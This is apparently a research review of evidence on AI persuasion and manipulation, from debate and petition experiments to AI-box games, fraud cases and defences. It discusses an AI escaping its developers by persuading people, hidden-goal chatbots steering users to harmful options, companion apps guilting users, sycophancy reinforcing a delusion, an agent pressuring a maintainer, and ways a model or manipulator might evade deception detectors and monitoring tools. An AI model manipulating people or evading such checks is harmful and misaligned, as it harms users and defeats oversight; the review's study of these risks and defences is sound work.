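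The effect on opponents was larger than the average effect. Among people who disagreed with the stance at the start, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on which group the human came from.

### The same AI at typing speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AIs wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to about 55 words. These slowed-down AIs tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of zero and a margin of error of less than two points.

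So the AI's lead seems to come from how much it can say in the time available. People who talked to the slowed-down AI gave ratings about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only about half as much. The AI made about 37 factual claims in a normal conversation and about 12 in a slow one. Across 13 groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, AI and humans did not clearly differ in persuasiveness.

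This is some evidence against the view that AI will win by subtler psychology. Undiscovered tactics should puzzle experts, but a debater would recognise this method immediately. Debaters train to produce a lot of evidence quickly, and the AI just produces more. The result doesn't rule out stranger tactics in later models, but it gives no sign of them.

This result also counts against the claim that the best humans are near the ceiling. In an ordinary text conversation they clearly aren't, because the AI's effect was about 50% larger than the elite debaters'. A sceptic could reply that the ceiling depends on the actions available, and that the debaters typed 54 words at a time while the AI sent 294. At equal speed the two tied, which could mean that both had reached the limit or that both were well below it. The AI could have been below it, since developers don't train their models to argue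 55 words at a time.

The coached debaters tied with the slowed-down AI despite making far fewer claims. Coaching raised the number of claims they made by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies that they ended up making between four and five, while the AI made about 12. The debaters must have made each claim more persuasive, or done something else useful that a count of claims misses. An AI that learned to do the same at full speed might be more persuasive than anything in the experiment.

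Writing even faster wouldn't make the AI much more persuasive. In a typical conversation of six or seven replies, it wrote about 1,900 words. At 250 words a minute, a participant needs nearly eight of the 14 minutes to read them and some of the rest to type, so the AI could at most double its output. Slowing it down cut its claims to a third and reduced its effect by about four points, so each doubling of claims seems to add two to three points.

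How much more persuasive an AI could become depends on why the number of claims matters, which the data don't show. Each claim might add a little. Or a given person might be moved by one particular argument, which an AI that makes 37 claims is more likely to include. In that case, an AI that understood people better could pick that argument first, and the number of claims would matter much less. Or a long list of reasons might impress people whatever is on it, in which case picking better arguments would gain almost nothing.

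The experiment was also harder on the humans than real work would be. They argued alone, and they couldn't paste in text because the organisers wanted to keep out AI-written answers. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained humans with simple tools, especially in teams. Four debaters sharing a file of prepared answers might close much of the gap.

### Training, size and personal details

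If information is what persuades people, an AI may not need to be cleverer to be more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues to find out what makes a model more persuasive.

| Change to the AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in its basic training | 1.6 |
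| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Larger models are more persuasive, but only by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, so adding ten points would take about two million times as much. Developers can get more from post-training, the later stage in which they shape how a model behaves. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o about seven months apart, and they differed in persuasiveness by more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

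Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method works a bit like the simulated listener that a superhuman persuader might use. It raised the effect of a small free model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. It helped OpenAI's and xAI's models much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

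Personal details helped surprisingly little. Some of the AIs knew the participant's opinion and reasons in advance, and some also had training that used facts such as age and party, but the gain never exceeded one point. This result doesn't support Alexander's expectation that a superintelligence would manipulate people by learning their hopes and fears, though the nine facts from the questionnaire don't capture those. An AI can also learn a good deal about a person during the conversation, which may leave less for the questionnaire to add.

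Telling the AI to use techniques from theories of persuasion also worked less well than telling it to give facts. Two of these techniques did worse than simply telling the AI to be as persuasive as it could: reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader listens and swaps personal stories.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the best choices for persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who disagreed at the start. They didn't find the hard psychological limit on persuasion that some theories propose. The 2026 experiments used newer models and found a shift of about 13 points. The comparison is rough because the people and issues differed, but AI's persuasiveness doesn't seem to be growing as fast as its ability in mathematics.

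### False claims that nobody noticed

When the AIs gave more facts, those facts were often less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking software rated 81 percent of the AIs' claims as accurate overall. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62 percent when it was instructed to use information and 78 percent under other instructions. Choosing the most persuasive replies also made the free models slightly less accurate.

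The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. Models probably make false claims because they run out of good ones when they have to produce 25 in a few minutes.

Participants in the 2026 experiments hardly noticed when their partner's claims were false. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up. People who heard more false claims felt they had learned more, as did people who heard more true ones.

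Mercier argues that people check what they hear against what they already believe. That can't help much with an unfamiliar statistic about hospital waiting times, because a figure that is 20 percent too high sounds just as plausible as the correct one. The participants also had little to lose by believing a wrong figure. Someone about to spend their own money based on that number would have more reason to look it up.

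### From opinions to signatures and donations

Changing someone's rating of a policy is easier than getting them to do something about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to get messages from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

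The AIs that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between changing opinions and getting signatures was 0.05, although 15 is too few to rule out a moderate link. Telling an AI to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. An AI free to mix all the strategies raised signing by 24 points, and one that helped people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.

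This may be because the two effects came from different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. The AI was good at getting supporters to do something they had no objection to, which is useful to a campaign but is little evidence that it could overcome resistance.

In the fourth of the 2026 experiments, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

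The AI did better than the canvassers at their own job, asking for donations to a charity they knew, though canvassers normally talk rather than type. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't include a slowed-down AI in this experiment, so nobody knows whether throughput explains the difference. The petition results are a reason to doubt that throughput, or at least the number of facts, explains it. But the AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, which is also information. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had influenced them, including questions about emotion, but that may only be because people who have just given money think well of whoever asked.

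### Why other studies found a tie

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in how persuasive AI and humans were. AI's average lead was 0.02 standard deviations, well within the margin of error.

But the studies differed a lot, and seven of the 12 comparisons had people read a single message. Typing slowly isn't a disadvantage for a human who has hours to write 200 words. In the 2025 experiments, AI was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, so the single-message comparisons left out most of what gives it an advantage. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old models.

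Two of the 12 come from Chen and colleagues, who compared a chatbot with videos. In their first experiment, a three-minute film of a teacher talking about his students moved opinions on immigration as much as the chatbot did. In the second, campaign advertisements of only 30 to 60 seconds did as well as the chatbot or slightly better. The chatbot was told to listen, show understanding and build rapport by seeming vulnerable, much like the deep canvassing that did badly elsewhere. It typically wrote about 260 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the teacher, who would have said about 450 at an ordinary speaking speed of 150 words a minute.

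An AI also roughly tied with humans in formal debates. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 405B take part in 100 written debates against 20 experienced debaters. Judges who didn't know which side was the AI gave it 51.2 percent of the wins, and it came sixth out of 21 on average score. It was clearer and more confident than the humans, but no better on evidence. If AI's lead comes from the number of facts it presents, a model with no advantage in evidence should tie. The model was also released in 2024, and the judges were spectators deciding who won, not people having their own objections answered by an AI.

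*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that whether AI was clearly more persuasive than humans depended on the model. People taking a quiz for money chatted with a partner who argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. They gave the partner's answer 67.5 percent of the time when the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 59.9 percent when it was a human who earned money for succeeding. The figure for DeepSeek v3 was 62.6 percent, which was not clearly higher than the human score on the same kinds of question. Both AIs wrote several times as many words as the humans. Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude's heavy use of words like "completely" explains some of its lead, but in the larger 2026 experiments, AI was more persuasive than the humans while using fewer such words.

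The best-known case of a human beating an AI at persuasion was a spoken debate in 2019, when IBM's Project Debater argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. Audience support for subsidies fell from 79 to 62 percent, though far more of the audience said the program had added to their knowledge than said Natarajan had. This was only one debate, and the program was much weaker than today's models, but it shows that the side with more information doesn't always win, at least when both sides are limited to the speed of speech.

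### What was left ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked everyone from their experiments to answer the questions again. On the policy issues, 2,782 people responded, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Among people who had been asked for money, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving four and a half months later.

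Most of the loss seems to happen early. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month. Chen and colleagues found that a little over half of the effect remained after five weeks, both for their chatbot and for the teacher's video.

A lasting effect of two points from one 14-minute conversation with a stranger is still large for political campaigning, though very small compared with what cult leaders achieve. Because the effect lasted, participants probably weren't just saying what the researchers wanted to hear. Hubbard's followers didn't return to their old opinions within months, but they also had other followers around them and kept hearing from him.

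An AI that someone consults regularly could reinforce its effect on their views. If it discussed the same issue with a person once a month, each conversation added 12.9 points, and 40 percent of the total shift remained by the next one, the shift would climb over time towards 21.5 points just after each conversation and 8.6 points just before the next. Nobody has tested whether effects add up like this. The AI would presumably run out of new facts, and people might get tired of it.

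One reason for doubt is that Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz. It began at about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point with each further question, while the humans stayed as persuasive as before. The decline came mostly from questions where Claude was arguing for a wrong answer. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it afterwards went along with Claude 60.5 percent of the time instead of 72.6 percent. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. People seem to be less forgiving of a machine, or of whatever in Claude's style made them notice.

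So an AI that wants to keep its influence has a reason to be right whenever the user can tell, as Barnes's assistant is.

### Labels and warnings

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling people that a message comes from an AI protects them from being persuaded, as it might if people discount a persuader they distrust. All 1,601 participants, who were American, read an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author.

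The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Those labeled as AI were about one point less persuasive than those labeled as human, a difference that could easily be chance, and no less persuasive than those with no label. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain why it had so little effect. But few participants had strong views on these policies, and the messages relied on evidence. An AI label might weaken a personal story more, because an AI has no personal history to describe.

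Other experiments seem to contradict this. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments to be less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But a reader can give an argument a low rating and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after the message, which is a more direct test of persuasion.

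Warnings look more promising. A general warning before the conversation gave people some protection, as did the cards that disclosed a chatbot's intention to persuade, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

### Strangers, keyboards and low stakes

All of this evidence comes from people who agreed to take part, usually for money. In the 2026 experiments they could leave after two exchanges, but they had come to have a conversation. People who would never sign up may be harder to persuade. AI's lead over humans was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

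The persuaders were strangers, which may have handicapped the humans more than the AI. A friend is persuasive largely because you have known her for years and she has been right before. A champion debater who meets someone for 14 minutes, without a name or a face, lacks that history. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians didn't take part, and a text chat would have kept them from using physical presence, as Lyndon Johnson did by standing very close to people.

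Typing matters even more, because the AI's lead seems to come from how much it can say in a given time. In the 95 seconds it took a debater to type 54 words, someone speaking at 150 words a minute could say almost 240. An AI talking aloud can't go much faster without becoming hard to follow. A spoken conversation would therefore remove most of its advantage in throughput, and most of its lead too if throughput is the whole explanation.

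Voice might help the AI in other ways, such as by making it more likeable, but there isn't much sign of that yet. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 616 people had spoken conversations with GPT-4o about a disputed political subject. The model flattered or agreed with nearly everyone, which affected how participants felt about the conversation but not how far their opinions changed. Nobody seems to have put elite debaters and current AIs through the same test by voice, although doing so would be fairly cheap and would show whether the machine has any advantage besides speed.

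The participants also had little at stake. Someone whose support for a planning law rises from 40 to 53 doesn't have to do anything differently the next day, and someone who gives away part of a £1 bonus is no poorer than before the experiment. People are presumably harder to persuade when their savings or jobs are at risk.

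## Whether people can be led to act against their own interests

An AI trying to escape from its developers would need people to take real risks, such as handing over a password or sending a large payment to a stranger. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to take such risks. There is less evidence on this than on whether AI can change people's opinions, partly because it is hard to say when someone has acted against their own interests.

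### What counts as acting against your interests

One workable definition is that an act goes against someone's interests if they would have rejected it beforehand, given the relevant facts and time to think. A woman who wires her savings to a swindler acts against her interests in this sense. A guard who takes a large bribe and never gets caught may not, although he betrays his employer. So a persuader who wants someone to break a duty can often reward the betrayal, which is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

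The word "beforehand" matters because persuasion can change what a person values. Suppose a chatbot persuades an accountant to leave his job and family for a commune, and a year later he says he has never been happier. The chatbot harmed him by his old values but did him a favour by his new ones. The same is true of a heavy drinker whose friends persuade him to stop, and most people would side with the friends. If researchers only ask people whether they regret a decision, they will miss manipulation thorough enough to change what those people value. Judging only by what people wanted earlier would count every such change as harm.

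*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) suggests that this problem could arise in practice. Fifty-three people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with one that wasn't. Only the first chatbot changed their ratings, by roughly 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the shift had grown to 1.0 to 2.1. The participants didn't realise the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, so they had no reason to complain. However, their views on punishment didn't change, and in the much larger political experiments the effects faded instead of growing. Someone should repeat this study with more people before anyone relies on it.

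Researchers also can't ethically let participants ruin themselves. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore separate two kinds of harm. "Process harm" occurs whenever a manipulator tries to bypass someone's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. "Outcome harm" requires a change in belief or behaviour that is bad for the person. They measured outcome harm by whether people moved towards the side the AI was promoting, which is a rather loose substitute for measuring whether the change was bad for them.

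### The AI-box games

In the AI-box games, one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another, who has firmly decided to keep it confined, to let it out. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. He promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in, but both let him out. According to *AI-Box Experiment*, an online summary of the games, other people later offered him up to $5,000 if he could get them to release him. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped in 2005, saying that losing had turned him into something he didn't like.

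Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to confine advanced AI in this way and said they couldn't imagine how it would persuade them, so the gatekeepers were not a random sample. Even if they had been, three wins out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

Other people have played too. Tuxedage, a pseudonymous player, lost two games as the AI. One lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words, with stakes of $300 to play and $750 if Tuxedage won. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and calls winning as the AI "ridiculously easy", despite the two earlier losses. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is another player's account of giving in.

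Nobody has a complete record of the games, and the ones people write about may not be typical, because a gatekeeper who just says no for two hours has little to write about. One player claims never to have lost as gatekeeper, and another recommends agreeing politely with everything the AI says and refusing anyway.

Yudkowsky's rules keep the conversations secret unless both players agree to publish. He wanted to stop readers from saying they would never have fallen for the winning argument. But secrecy also stops outsiders from finding out whether the argument would work outside the game. For example, a gatekeeper might give in because the other player says a win would make the public take AI risk seriously, which is an argument a real AI couldn't use. The rule against real-world inducements seems to forbid this argument, but nobody outside the game can check whether a player used it.

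The players also knew that no AI would escape. Someone who says he was the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's third win later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the stakes, and that Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a real reason to win. An article also called *AI-box experiment*, on a wiki hostile to Yudkowsky, says he beat his own followers and lost to outsiders. Either explanation fits, but two losses are too few to tell whether money, belief or bad luck made the difference.

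The game also takes away most of a real guard's defences. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the person playing the AI can announce that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper wants to test the AI's cure for cancer, the same person decides how the test turns out. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee of gatekeepers but said he didn't have time to run them.

The games are decent evidence that people who say they can't imagine giving in can be wrong, but poor evidence of how often a guard with a job to lose would give in.

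### A voice on the telephone

Crimes are better evidence on this point because the victims don't think they are in an experiment. For about ten years, someone posing as a police officer phoned American fast-food restaurants and told managers that an employee had stolen something. On the caller's instructions, some managers detained and strip-searched the employee. Police learned of about 70 such calls. In a 2004 case in Mount Washington, Kentucky, the abuse lasted more than three hours. It ended after a maintenance man refused to take part and the assistant manager phoned her boss, who knew nothing about it.

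The assistant manager did something terrible because a stranger with an invented title told her to. It was against her own interests, since she lost her job and was convicted of a crime. So a persuader without superhuman skill can sometimes get someone to do something extreme over the phone. But nobody knows how many managers hung up. As with scam emails, a caller who can keep trying new restaurants needs only a few people to obey.

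Prisoners rarely talk their way out of prison, as one sceptic of superpersuasion points out, but some have persuaded staff to help them escape. In 2015 Joyce Mitchell, who supervised a prison tailor shop in New York State, smuggled in tools for two murderers who had spent months winning her over. They escaped, but she lost her nerve and did not meet them with a car as planned. She went to prison for helping them.

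### Fitness trackers, funds and supplements

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and a clothes shop for a customer with a fixed budget. Others decided how to handle emotional problems such as a quarrel with a close friend. For the purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost more than the budget, and one with a low price and a hidden subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

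One version of the AI tried to help. Another had secret instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. With either manipulative version, people shifted to a harmful option in about 60 percent of the purchases. The paper gives two figures for the helpful version, 28 and 36 percent. For the emotional problems, people shifted in about 42 percent of cases with the manipulative versions and 13 percent with the helpful one.

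These effects are large, and the list of tactics added almost nothing to them. Most people found the manipulative versions helpful. Among people making purchases, only 13 percent of those who talked to the second version and 29 percent of those who talked to the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

But participants weren't spending their own money, so they had little reason to resist. The harmful products also had attractions, such as a low price, which made them easier to sell than the fourth hotel, which is worse in every way. The study shows that AI can manipulate people in a test like this, but not whether it does so better than a person would, because no human salesman took part.

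Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. Some read cards that favoured one side. Others talked to an AI that had a hidden goal of promoting one side and, in some cases, instructions to use manipulative tactics. The table shows how many people who started on the opposite side switched, and how many then gave up or risked part of a small bonus.

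| Percentage of people who… | Read cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched funds | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Switched sides on a policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Switched supplements | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Risked bonus money on their investment plan | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Gave bonus money to a political cause | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement | 10 | 10 | 11 |

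The AI changed what people said much more than what they did with money. The only clear effect on money was in the investment study, where it isn't obvious that anyone acted against their interests. The AI promoted the cautious fund to some people and the risky one to others. Participants believed that the money they risked would double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, risking £1 would return about £1.17 on average, so taking the risk was sensible.

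In the policy study, telling the AI to manipulate people made it do so more often, but people switched sides at about the same rate as when it had only a hidden goal. The share of its replies containing a manipulative tactic was 30 percent with the instruction and 9 percent with only the hidden goal. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change people less, while those that disparaged a group tended to change them more. These counts are rough because software identified the tactics and agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of the difficult cases.

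Results also varied by country. People in India often responded differently from those in Britain and the United States, so a persuader or a defence that works well in one place may do worse in another.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sum. Participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who first talked to ChatGPT chose to give an average of £25.80, those who talked to another participant £28.30, and those who got no advice £30.40. These differences could easily be due to chance. Yet people rated the AI's advice as far more convincing than the human advice.

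ChatGPT had no instructions to persuade anyone, so the result isn't evidence of a failed attempt at manipulation. It mostly went along with people. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested giving about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. The study is still a warning that people can find an AI very convincing and then do what they would have done anyway. The stakes were also lower than they appear. If there was one prize for roughly 420 people, promising £30 of it cost each person about 7 pence on average.

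A better test, which none of these three studies ran, would give an AI and an experienced salesman the same goal and let participants lose money they had already earned. The amount could be small enough to be ethical, say a day's pay, and the researchers could return it afterwards.

### Attachment, delusion and self-harm

Tens of millions of people report using AI companions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that when users said goodbye, more than a third of the replies from companion apps used tactics such as guilt or a hint about something the user would miss. In experiments, these tactics made people send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, often because they were curious or annoyed. Staying another five minutes is a small thing, but the tactics kept people talking after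 they had decided to leave.

It is harder to show that chatbots cause serious harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, those shares are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. But some of these people would have been ill without ChatGPT. If its users died by suicide at the global rate, about 1,400 would do so every week even if the chatbot had no effect.

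Many of the best-known cases come from lawsuits, which begin with one side's account. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by several other families, but a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death.

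Some other cases are better documented, through court proceedings and published transcripts. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a companion chatbot about his plan, and it had encouraged him. But he had already applied for jobs that might have brought him near the royal family, so the chatbot seems to have supported an existing idea.

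Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT in 2025. He came to believe he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. The New York Times obtained the whole conversation and reported that he asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and that ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He finally described his discovery to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

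These cases don't suggest much skill at manipulation. ChatGPT had no plan to make Brooks neglect his work, and it didn't ask him for money, as a con artist would have. A chatbot that agrees with nearly everyone will eventually agree with someone who has a dangerous belief. Maier and colleagues also found that people rated an adviser as less manipulative the more it agreed with them, so agreement may make them less wary.

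Still, the cases don't all involve people who were obviously vulnerable beforehand. They also show what a persuader could achieve by finding the right people. An AI that wanted helpers could talk to a million users and try to recruit only the few who were lonely or convinced that it was conscious, which would take patience and good records more than charm.

Some people resist pressure from an AI. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on an agent that pressured a software maintainer, who refused.

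### Telling when someone is lying

People can't reliably tell when someone is lying. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were telling the truth. They were right about 54 percent of the time, recognising 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of true statements. Most of them watched or listened to strangers and couldn't check the facts. Adults are about as accurate when judging children.

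Checking a person's story against evidence makes it much easier to judge whether they are lying. Also in 2006, Maria Hartwig and colleagues taught police trainees to hold back their evidence until a suspect had committed to a story. The trainees then interviewed people who had or hadn't taken part in a mock theft. They correctly judged whether the person was lying in 85 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent for trainees without the lesson.

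A cleverer liar could fit its story to all the evidence it knew the listener had, but not deliberately to evidence it didn't know about. If an AI says that it spent the night analysing sales figures, and doesn't know that the computer keeps a separate log, the log could expose the lie however intelligent the AI is. Checking claims against such logs becomes a weaker defence as the AI gets access to more of them.

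In text, an AI also has no face or voice that could reveal deception, though this may hardly matter because people learn so little from faces. Most of Sabour's participants never mentioned a hidden motive, and people in the political experiments barely noticed inaccurate claims.

Machines may detect lies better than people do. In 2024 Alicia von Schenk and colleagues trained a program to judge whether written statements about people's weekend plans were true. It was right about 67 percent of the time, while human judges did no better than chance. Researchers can also look for signs of lying in an AI's internal activity. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a simple detector on this activity in a Llama model. It caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive replies in their tests, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. Nobody can use this method on a human swindler,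 but ordinary users can't use it on a chatbot on a company's server either. A more capable model might also learn to lie without producing the activity that the detector picks up.

### Second opinions, delays and shared authority

The maintenance man in Kentucky could see what was wrong because he hadn't spent hours on the phone with a fake policeman. A second opinion works best when the second person has heard nothing from the persuader, so it works badly when the persuader supplies that person. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong got a message asking for a secret payment and suspected fraud. He then joined a video call where everyone he saw, including the finance director and several colleagues, was fake, and he sent about $25 million.

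He would have been safer if he had called a colleague on a number he already had. That would work even against a much more capable AI, unless the AI controlled the phone system or had already won over the colleague. The second possibility is more worrying, because an AI that has honestly helped one employee for years can let her do the persuading, and her colleagues will listen because they have no reason to doubt her.

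Delay gives a person time to calm down and talk to somebody else. British banks can hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they suspect fraud. Mitchell had time to think about what driving the car would mean for her, and she didn't go. Delay should remain useful against a persuader that relies on panic, however clever it is. It does much less against an assistant that the person consults every day, because the assistant can keep persuading them during the delay.

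Requiring several people's consent protects best against manipulation when they decide separately. Suppose an AI can win over one employee in ten. If a payment needs approval from two employees who check it independently, the AI succeeds 1 percent of the time. But if the second employee signs 80 percent of what the first has already signed, it succeeds 8 percent of the time, so the second signature hardly helps. The protection also weakens if both employees ask the same AI for advice. A company can reduce this risk by giving the second person different information and a reason to say no, such as praise for catching mistakes.

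AI advisers can help people resist manipulation when they have nobody to ask. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested software that monitors a conversation with a chatbot, labels manipulative tactics such as flattery and explains what the chatbot's goal may be. All 488 participants sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. Those who had the software moved 78 percent less towards that goal than those who didn't.

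That is a much bigger effect than a general warning seems likely to have, but everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative AI, so we can't tell how often the software would make people reject good advice. A label that said "don't trust this" beside every message might also have worked very well. In an earlier trial with 12 people, most ignored a detailed panel listing every trick the AI had used so far and paid more attention to short labels under the messages.

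The early version of the software looked for 17 known tactics. An AI might get past it by using a tactic not on that list, or by giving honest advice for a year before telling a single lie. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a similar tool, which its makers tested on manipulative messages placed at known points in a script. This is a sensible way to measure errors, but it can't show how well the tool would work against a manipulator that had studied it.

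A better adviser would need to be about as capable as the persuader and have no reason to side with it. Gemini helped Brooks because it hadn't spent three weeks agreeing with him. A second copy of the model that had been agreeing with him, with the same memory of the conversation, might have reassured him again. As AIs improve, people will also find it harder to tell which is right when two of them disagree.

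Limiting what one person can do relies less on anyone's judgment. A bank clerk who can send no more than £10,000 can't send a million, however persuasive the caller is. The caller would have to reach someone who can raise the limit. If that takes two managers in different offices and an overnight wait, either manager might phone the customer to check.
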